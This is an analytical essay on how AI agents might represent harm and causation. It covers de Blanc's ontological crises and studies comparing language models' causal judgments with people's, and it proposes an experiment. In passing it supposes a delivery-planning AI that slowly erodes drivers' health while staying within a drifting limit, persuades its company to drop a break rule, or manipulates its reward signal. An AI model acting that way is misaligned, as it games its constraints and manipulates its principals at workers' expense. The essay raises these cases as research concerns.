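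The reply recovers causal structure but not causal selection, which an agent does not need in order to compare interventions. Hitchcock's position resembles Russell's, except that he accepts causal structure and denies that it comes in the form "C causes E". He suggests that philosophers who look for an objective relation of that form are mistaken, because they expect the objective basis of everyday causal claims to have the same grammar as the claims. He is happy to keep the everyday concept, including the values it carries, for praise and blame. An agent that took no part in praising and blaming would have no obvious use for it.

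### What would become of an aversion to harm?

An AI may have a goal that mentions harm before it has a model good enough to cause these problems. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this kind of situation an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goals are stated in terms that its improved model of the world no longer contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer use its old definition to work out how good a state of the world is.

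Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those effects. An agent that pursues the signal may learn to manipulate it.

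His own proposal is to translate the goal. Let U be the agent's utility function, which gives a value to every state in the old model. We look for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and value each new state x by the old state it corresponds to:

new value of x = U(φ(x))

The map can send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities, and the agent then uses the average. De Blanc chooses the map by how well each model can imitate the other. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get nearly the same prediction as in the original model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will perceive should also match.

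De Blanc tested this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search program matches each end to the same end and splits the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal is to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models, and the computation becomes unmanageable when they are large.

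The corridor is easy because its right-hand end behaves differently from everywhere else and the agent can see when it is there, but harm may not be like that. Suppose an agent's old model has one state in which the professor harmed the receptionist and another in which the assistant did. If both states lead to the same later events and perceptions, we can swap them in any map without changing its score. De Blanc requires that the labels on states make no difference, so his method gives no reason to prefer either map. If the old model also predicts that the receptionist will complain to the professor and not to the assistant, the states behave differently and the method can distinguish them. The translation can therefore preserve a norm through its effects on people, but not through the word "harm" alone.

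If the translation fails, the aversion could go wrong in several ways, three of which follow from the earlier parts of the argument. These three are inferred possibilities, not findings about any existing system. Suppose an AI plans routes and shifts for a delivery company and has learned from training to avoid plans that harm people. A driver on a route it chose knocks down a cyclist.

The AI might count every contributor as having harmed the cyclist, including the driver, the AI itself, the customer who ordered the parcel, and the cyclist, who could have stayed at home. It then couldn't avoid doing harm by refusing to act, because its inaction would also contribute to injuries somewhere. If its aversion to harm comes in degrees, it might look for the plan under which the fewest people get hurt, treating injuries it fails to prevent just like those it brings about. That would make it careful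 with its own drivers, but it would also give it as much reason to stop a stranger's skiing holiday as to stop a driver from speeding.

Or the AI might conclude that nobody harmed the cyclist, because nothing in its model deserves to be singled out as the cause. Its aversion would still exist but would never apply to anything, so it would plan its routes as if the training had not happened. This could be hard to notice from its answers to factual questions, because it would still accurately estimate how many people a plan was likely to injure, but wouldn't count those injuries against the plan.

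The last possibility is that the AI relies on its own frequencies instead of people's norms. If it uses the usual outcome as the default, sufficiently common injuries no longer count as harms. Suppose a driver's well-being is 1 without back pain and 0.7 with it, and that most drivers have it. A plan that leaves a driver at 0.7 causes a harm of 0.3 compared with a healthy back, but no harm compared with the usual outcome. People often avoid this result by comparing what happened with what ought to have happened, even if that is rare.

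A default based on frequency can also drift, because the AI's own plans affect what is usual. Suppose the AI rejects any plan that would leave drivers' health more than 0.05 below the default, and resets the default each year to the previous year's average. If the drivers start out healthy, at 1, it could shorten their breaks a little every year, lowering their health to 0.95, then to 0.90, and reaching 0.70 after six years without breaking its limit. With the default fixed at 1, it would have had to stop after the first year.

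Relying on frequencies would not always mislead an AI. It would still count a waiter who nearly always gets a tip as harmed when he doesn't get one. And when either of two factors is enough to injure someone, ranking by frequency favours the more common one, so the AI would not overlook a widespread danger as a cause. But it could fail to count the resulting injury as a harm if that injury had become the default.

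None of this has to happen. The programmers of de Blanc's agent wrote its goal by hand in terms of states they understood. An AI that learns an aversion from examples, most of which people have described in their own words, may learn the ordinary notion of harm, including its norms. A better model of the world would still represent that notion for as long as people used it, so there would be no crisis. The LessWrong wiki entry on *Ontological Crisis* mentions that an AI could threaten humanity's existence if it keeps using its old goals, or could be too confused about the world to threaten anyone. The delivery planner fits neither description well, because it has a better model of the world than before and its old goal would be safe enough if it could still apply it.

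Tying the aversion to people's norms creates a problem similar to de Blanc's worry about reward signals. If harm is whatever people would call harm, the AI can do less of it by changing what people call harm. The delivery planner might persuade the company to drop its rule about breaks, and a tired driver would then have less to complain about. The AI's designers could prevent this by fixing the norms as they stood when training ended, but the AI would then keep applying those norms after everyone else had found good reasons to change them.

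## Do language models pick causes by norms as people do?

An AI that learns from human writing could pick up the human way of choosing causes. Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and developers usually then tune them to follow instructions. They are the obvious systems to test because the text they learn from is full of people saying what caused what, and because researchers can give them the same stories as human participants and compare the answers.

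### The psychologists' own stories

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 144 stories from 20 articles on causal judgment. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is riding it when Billy climbs on, although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks under their weight. For each story, 25 people answered a yes-or-no question, in this case whether Billy caused the horse to break. Two experts labelled the factors that the original researchers had varied, including the causal structure, the normality of the event and the kind of norm.

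Nie and colleagues called a story ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes. By that standard, 46 stories were ambiguous, and people said yes to 48 and no to 50. A program that always answered "no" would therefore agree with people on 35% of the stories. In 2023, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, did only a little better, agreeing on 43%, with a margin of error of about six points. Anthropic's first Claude model agreed on 36%.

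The effect of norms is more informative than overall agreement. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say that an event caused the outcome when the event was abnormal. The smallest models showed no such tendency, while text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, showed a stronger one than people did. People, GPT-4 and Claude tended to pick violations of prescriptive norms as causes, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned towards violations of statistical norms.

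These figures can mislead because they average over conjunctive and disjunctive stories, and people's ratings move in opposite directions in the two. Suppose that a broken norm raises people's agreement by 40 points when both factors are needed and lowers it by 20 when either is enough. With equal numbers of each kind of story, the average effect is a 10-point rise. A model that added 25 points in both kinds would then seem more sensitive to norms than people are, even though it missed the drop when either factor is enough. The strong tendency in text-davinci-003 could be of this kind.

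Two smaller checks bear on why the models differed from people. Nie and colleagues asked each of four models to explain ten of its causal answers that disagreed with people's. One of the small models got the facts of the story wrong in eight of its explanations, while GPT-4 made no such errors, so GPT-4's disagreements probably did not come from misreading. In the second check, text-davinci-002 labelled the causal factors in the stories with 85.5% accuracy after seeing a few examples, although its own verdicts agreed with people's on only 38% of the stories. A model can evidently recognise the features that sway people without those features affecting its answers in the same way.

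### Adding a theory of actual causation

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tried to bring models closer to people by making them follow an explicit procedure:

1. The model lists the events in the story, their order and whether each occurred.
2. For each possible cause, it fills in a set of yes-or-no values. Three are causal: whether the event was an actual cause by a formal definition that Halpern and Pearl developed, whether it was necessary, and whether it was sufficient. The other two record whether it broke a norm and whether someone did it knowingly.
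3. An algorithm turns these values into a "yes" or a "no".

In their example, a version of the factory story, Janet forgets to oil the machine. Kate, whose job it isn't, notices but doesn't oil it either. Janet's omission gets a "yes" for breaking a norm, while Kate's gets a "no" for breaking a norm but a "yes" for acting knowingly. When an outcome requires several events, the algorithm counts any of them as a cause if it broke a norm or someone did it knowingly. It therefore counts Kate's omission as a cause, as most people do.

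The test material comes from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. It isn't independent of MoCa, because Nie and colleagues had submitted an earlier version of their stories to the collection that Big-Bench Hard was drawn from. Zhang and colleagues kept 133 stories and made 30 more by asking about a different event. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then rewrote 155 of these six times each in new settings, bringing the total to 1,093 stories. The correct answer was "yes" for 53.8% of them.

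The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models at each stage.

| Model | Question alone | With step 1 | With steps 1 and 2 | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
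| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 67.2 |

For most of these models, nearly all of the gain came from the last step. Working out whether an event broke a norm helped them little until the algorithm specified how to use that information. The experiment doesn't show how much the norm value contributes on its own, because Zhang and colleagues removed whole steps rather than single values.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, did worst with the question alone. QwQ-32B barely beat a program that always says "yes". The scores don't show in which direction the models erred, so they don't establish that more reasoning makes a model treat every necessary factor as equally a cause. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges differently from a person. The correct answer is whatever most people said, and four people who each judged 100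 of the stories averaged 65.75%.

The benchmark also favours the method, because Zhang and colleagues checked that their algorithm gives the stored answer for every rewritten story. A model that filled in all the values correctly and followed the algorithm would score 100% on those stories. The original stories in Big-Bench Hard are a fairer test, and on those the method raised GPT-4's score on questions about causes from 62.5% to 74.6%.

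A higher score still doesn't mean that the procedure selects causes as people do. When either of two simultaneous events is enough to cause the outcome, the algorithm picks the one with more responsibility, which the model assesses from the two values for norms and knowledge. When both events are needed and neither broke a norm or was done knowingly, the algorithm looks only at their order. We can apply these rules to Billy and Suzy, who set off a motion detector by arriving at the same moment. We assume that neither knows about the detector and that breaking a rule makes a person more responsible. The last column shows which way people's ratings move when Billy isn't allowed to be there.

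| Structure | Did this person cause it? | Billy allowed | Billy not allowed | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Billy | No | Yes | Rise |
| Both needed | Suzy | No | No | Fall |
| Either enough | Billy | Yes | Yes | Fall |
| Either enough | Suzy | Yes | No | Hardly change |

Only the first row clearly matches. The algorithm doesn't grade its answers, so the second and third rows could hide smaller changes. The fourth row contradicts the human result, because the algorithm produces supersession in the structure where people don't show it. The norm value also doesn't distinguish rare events from forbidden ones, so the algorithm can't reproduce the weaker effect that rarity has on people.

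### Do models blend the usual with the ideal?

If language models, like people, mix what is usual with what is ideal when they generate possibilities, they share one of the tendencies that the two-test model uses to explain how people select causes.

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with an invented hobby called glubbing. They gave it the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a distribution with an average of 45, and a grade for each person. In one version, glubbing was healthy and longer hours earned better grades. In the other, the reverse was true. When asked for the average, GPT-4 gave a figure close to the true one in both versions. When asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 46.7 when longer hours were better and 36.5 when shorter hours were better. These answers did not shift reliably when the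 grades were random.

A second experiment used familiar quantities, such as hours of television a day. In 24 of 36 cases, GPT-4's first number was on the ideal side of the average it had given. This is much weaker evidence than the count suggests, because most of the first numbers were close to three whatever the question. GPT-4 gave 3.7 for a person's daily calories and 3.2 for hours of sleep. For most quantities its ideal was lower than its average, so an answer of about three would fall on the ideal side whenever the average was above three.

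In a third experiment, GPT-4 read short descriptions, such as one of an uninspiring high-school teacher, and rated how average, how ideal and how typical each was as an example of its category. For 39 of 46 descriptions, its typicality rating differed from its averageness rating in the direction of the ideal. This resembles Bear and Knobe's finding that people's notion of normality mixes the average with the ideal.

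*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) later extended the work to areas such as public health and economic trends. The group's summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports a drift towards the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models. The drift was stronger in larger models and in those developers had tuned to follow instructions or produce answers people prefer. If this pattern carries over to causal judgment, norms would have more influence on more capable models, at least those trained like these. But the experiments involved giving numbers and examples, not choosing between two causes.

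A model's ideals may also differ from people's. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal value for 19 of the familiar quantities, while people's average ideal was zero for only one. For example, people put the ideal share of high-school students who drink at about 14%. A model that used its own ideal as the default for harm would classify as departures some things that many people consider ordinary.

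Asking a tuned model for a single answer may also be a poor way to find out which possibilities it treats as likely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models can describe a distribution correctly even though their individual answers don't follow it, and attributes this to instruction tuning. Some of the drift in tuned models could therefore be a general failure to sample. That can't fully explain glubbing, because the answers changed when the grades were reversed.

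### Better at probabilities

Two studies compared models with people on problems where either of two independent causes can produce an effect. Both used the same human data, from 48 undergraduates who read, for instance, that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students then judged, from 0 to 100, how likely one factor was given the state of one or both of the others.

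By textbook standards, people make two mistakes in this task. Once they know the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make them judge the other less likely. This is called explaining away, and people do it too little. When they know nothing about the effect, they judge one cause more likely after learning that the other was present, although the two are independent.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, tested four models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus showed explaining away, GPT-4o more strongly than people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not and raised their estimates instead. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models. Most of them explained away more strongly than people and treated the two causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed much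 the same pattern even when the researchers replaced the names of the factors with random strings or added irrelevant text.

This is a shift towards textbook causal inference. However, the models mostly treated the stated causes as enough to produce the effect, while people allowed for unmentioned causes. The instructions did not specify which assumption was right, and people's assumption is often better in ordinary life.

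Neither study measured causal selection. The participants and the models had to estimate whether a cause was present, whereas someone reading about the professor and the assistant already knows that both took pens, so there is nothing to explain away. No factor in either study involved breaking a rule. A model could make all these estimates perfectly and still name the professor as the cause. The 2025 study lists judgments of actual causation as future work.

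### A test that would tell us more

A brief search found no study that measured abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation separately in models released in 2026. None of the studies described here tested a model on who harmed whom, and there was no separate search for studies that did.

A sufficient test would start with new stories, since models may have read the published ones along with their results. Each would come in a conjunctive and a disjunctive version, and in each version the event could be ordinary, forbidden or merely rare. People would rate the same stories. The combinations matter because different habits produce different patterns of change in the rating of the abnormal event:

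| What guides the rating | Forbidden, both needed | Forbidden, either enough | Rare, both needed | Rare, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection as people do it | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Favouring whoever broke a rule | Rises | Rises | No change | No change |
| Frequencies alone | No change | No change | Rises | Falls |
| Causal structure alone | No change | No change | No change | No change |

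A model that has learned how people talk about causes can reproduce their ratings whatever guides its decisions, so ratings alone would not be enough. The test needs to cover, in separate conversations, what the model says most people would answer, how it rates the causes itself, and what it does when it has to act. Its knowledge of what most people would answer can also be tested indirectly. On Harding and colleagues' account, someone who knows that thatched roofs are rarer than droughts, and hears that a house burned down because of its roof, should infer that the fire needed both. A model that draws this inference has learned the human pattern, even if it doesn't follow the pattern in its own choices.

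The choice is the hardest part to design. If a model rejects a plan that breaks a rule, it may just be avoiding rule-breaking. A test of supersession can avoid this problem by keeping the model's own act permitted and varying whether someone else's act is.

Suppose a model plans deliveries for a warehouse and has instructions not to harm the staff. It can charge a van at noon, which is always allowed, or at night, which costs slightly more. A contractor runs a heater at noon on half of all days. If the circuit fails, the staff are sent home and lose an afternoon's pay. In one version, the circuit fails only if the charger and the heater are both on. In the other, either one is enough to make it fail.

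| Structure | Chance of failure, charging at noon | Chance of failure, charging at night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either enough | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The experimenter then varies whether the site allows or bans the heater, while keeping how often it is used the same. A planner that compared only the consequences of its options would make the same choice in both cases. One that selected causes as people do should be more willing to charge at noon when the heater is banned, because the contractor then seems to be the one who harmed the staff. But this should happen only when both appliances are needed to cause the harm. If the ban had the same effect whether or not both were needed, that would suggest a simpler habit of blaming rule-breakers.

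The planner might also assume that a banned heater runs less often, regardless of the frequency given in the story, so the experimenter should ask it to estimate how often the heater runs. Human participants would need to make the same choice as the planner, because the experiments on supersession collected ratings, not decisions. Repeated answers from a tuned model can be nearly identical, so a thousand answers to one story don't amount to a thousand participants, and the evidence has to come from many different stories.

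Researchers could test whether the influence of norms fades as models improve by running these experiments on a series of models from the same developer, before and after instruction tuning where possible. The probability tasks that Dettki and colleagues used could separately measure how well each model handles causal structure. If mechanistic understanding displaces norms, the effect of the heater ban should shrink as scores on those tasks rise, even while the models still correctly predict whom people would name. If the drift towards the ideal in larger models extends to causes, the effect should grow. If the ratings keep the human pattern but the choices lose it, asking a model who harmed whom would be a poor way to predict what it would do when told to avoid harm.
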